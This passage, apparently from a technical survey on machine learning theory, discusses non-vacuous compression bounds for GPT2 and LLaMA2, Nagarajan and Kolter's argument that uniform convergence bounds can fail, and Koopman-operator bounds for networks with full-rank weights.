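| GPT2, 124 million, Monarch | 7.65 | 75.9% |
| GPT2, 124 million, rounding only | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT2, 774 million, rounding only | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion, 2-bit weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
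| LLaMA2, 70 billion, 2-bit weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |

Lotfi and colleagues call a bound vacuous if it is no better than random guessing, which has a loss of 15.62 bits per token for GPT2 and 14.97 for LLaMA2. All the bounds in the table are below these values. The GPT2 bounds are also below 10.5 bits, the best bound for a Markov chain that predicts from the last few tokens alone, so they reflect more than simple word statistics.

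These bounds do not need low-rank or Kronecker structure to be non-vacuous, since rounding an ordinary GPT2 model gives a slightly better bound than any of the structured forms. The large number of tokens matters more, because it allows long codes. The LLaMA2 bounds use 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per weight, the complexity term for the error rate is about 0.06 for 7 billion weights and 0.20 for 70 billion, which is why the larger model has the worse bound even though it fits the data better.

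The theorem bounds the average loss on next tokens redrawn for each context in the training data, and it does not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so memorising the observed ones would not be enough for a low loss. Across GPT2 models of different sizes, an estimate of the quantity they bound had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

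Later work shortens the codes and addresses the penalty for model size. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) rounds weights to 4 bits and uses the variance of the losses. Its bounds tighten as models grow, provided the training data grow with them. *Requential Coding* (2026) obtains bounds that improve with model size even on a fixed set of 2 billion tokens. Codes based on rounding are competitive with it only for small models trained on unusually many tokens. Its bound still applies to a replacement for the trained network, in this case a student model distilled from it.

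### When uniform bounds fail

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that bounding the generalisation gap for every network in a class may be unsuitable for overparameterised networks. In their first experiment, they trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on MNIST, one example at a time, until the margin was at least 10 on 99% of the training data. As the number of training examples $N$ increased, the test error fell as $N^{-0.43}$, while the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $N$ and norm-based bounds, including that of Bartlett and colleagues, grew as $N^{0.68}$. At these rates, 16 times as much data reduces the error by a factor of about 3.3 and increases the bounds by a factor of about 6.6. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

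Covers that count parameters are less exposed to this problem, because the norms are inside a logarithm. In the bound of Ledent and colleagues for a whole network, the product of the layers' spectral norms has the exponent $p/(p+2)$. If that product grows in proportion to $N$ and the soft ranks do not change, the leading term scales as

$$N^{\frac{p}{p+2}-\frac12}.$$

The bound stays constant at $p=2$, but falls as $N^{-1/6}$ at $p=1$ and as $N^{-1/2}$ at $p=0$. A small $p$ therefore makes the bound less sensitive to growing norms, as long as the weights are close to low rank.

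The theoretical part of the objection is harder to answer. Nagarajan and Kolter consider the smallest class that a uniform bound could use, which contains only the classifiers that training actually produces on typical data sets. They construct a linear example in which even this class gives a nearly vacuous bound:

1. Each input has a signal part, which determines the label $y=\pm1$, and a noise part of squared length about 32. The noise has many more dimensions than there are examples.
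2. One step of gradient descent from zero adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal then contributes $4y$ to the output on any input.
3. On a new input, the noise contributes almost nothing, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The classifier is therefore almost always right.
4. On a training input, the noise contributes about $32y$, because the classifier contains that same noise vector. Reversing the noise of every training input changes the output from about $36y$ to $-28y$, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.
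5. The reversed data set is as likely as the original. A uniform bound cannot exclude all such data sets, so it must allow for a classifier with a test error near 0 and an error of 1 on a typical sample.

They found the same pattern in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every new point, although its test error was small.

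This result is consistent with a non-vacuous covering bound. If a structured class has a small enough cover, the gap is small for every network in it, so no such failure can occur. A network trained with Kronecker factors from the start can therefore have a valid guarantee at 60,000 examples, as in the audit. Nagarajan and Kolter also do not rule out that uniform bounds work with weight decay or other explicit regularisation. Their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, but they add that existing methods are in effect two-sided, including those usually stated in one direction.

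The objection is stronger against arguments that use a nearby structured network to explain why an unrestricted one generalizes. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a simple classifier with a good bound. But it also changes the output by about 32 on every training input, so a compression argument cannot transfer the guarantee to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that bounds for compressed networks may succeed because compression removes the part that causes the failure.

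### Networks with full-rank weights

Low rank cannot be the only reason for good generalisation. In *Koopman-based generalization bound*, Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues (2023) cite experiments from *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) in which networks with high-rank weights generalise well, and derive a bound that is smallest for a kind of full-rank matrix.

Their proof reads the network from the output backwards. The Koopman operator of a layer $f$ takes a function $g$ to the composition $g\circ f$. This operation is linear in $g$ even when $f$ is nonlinear, so the network becomes a product of linear operators applied to its final function. The norms of these operators then bound the Rademacher complexity. For an invertible $d\times d$ weight matrix with largest singular value $s_1\ge1$, the contribution of the weights is

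$$s_1^{\alpha}\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sqrt{\frac{s_1}{s_i}},$$

where $\alpha>0$ depends on the smoothness of the functions considered. The product comes from the determinant of the matrix, which enters through a change of variables.

Every singular value of an orthogonal matrix is 1, so the factor is 1 at any width. A bound that uses a product of Frobenius norms has a factor of about 32 million for five orthogonal layers of width 1,000. The audit's cover for unrestricted matrices also gives a vacuous bound for these layers with 60,000 examples.

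The Koopman factor grows very quickly away from this case. If half the singular values of a 1000 by 1000 matrix fall from 1 to 0.9, the factor rises from 1 to about $2.7\times10^{11}$. It is infinite for a singular matrix, so the basic bound does not apply to the audit's rank-10 layers. Hashimoto and colleagues give versions for singular matrices, but these require a modified network. The theory also excludes nonsmooth activations such as ReLU, and the operator norms of the permitted activations are hard to estimate. *Why High-rank Neural Networks Generalize?* (2025) develops the Koopman approach further.

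On a small regression problem, the weight-dependent part of the bound fell along with the generalisation error during training. With 1,000 MNIST examples, a penalty that discouraged large norms and small determinants improved test accuracy. These results suggest that the singular values matter, but they do not show that the complete bound is non-vacuous.

A rank-based bound and a Koopman bound can both be valid, because each gives a sufficient condition for a small gap. They may also suit different layers of one network. Hashimoto and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value tended to fall during training in the second layer and rise in the third and fourth. They propose using the Koopman bound for layers near the input and existing norm-based bounds for layers near the output.
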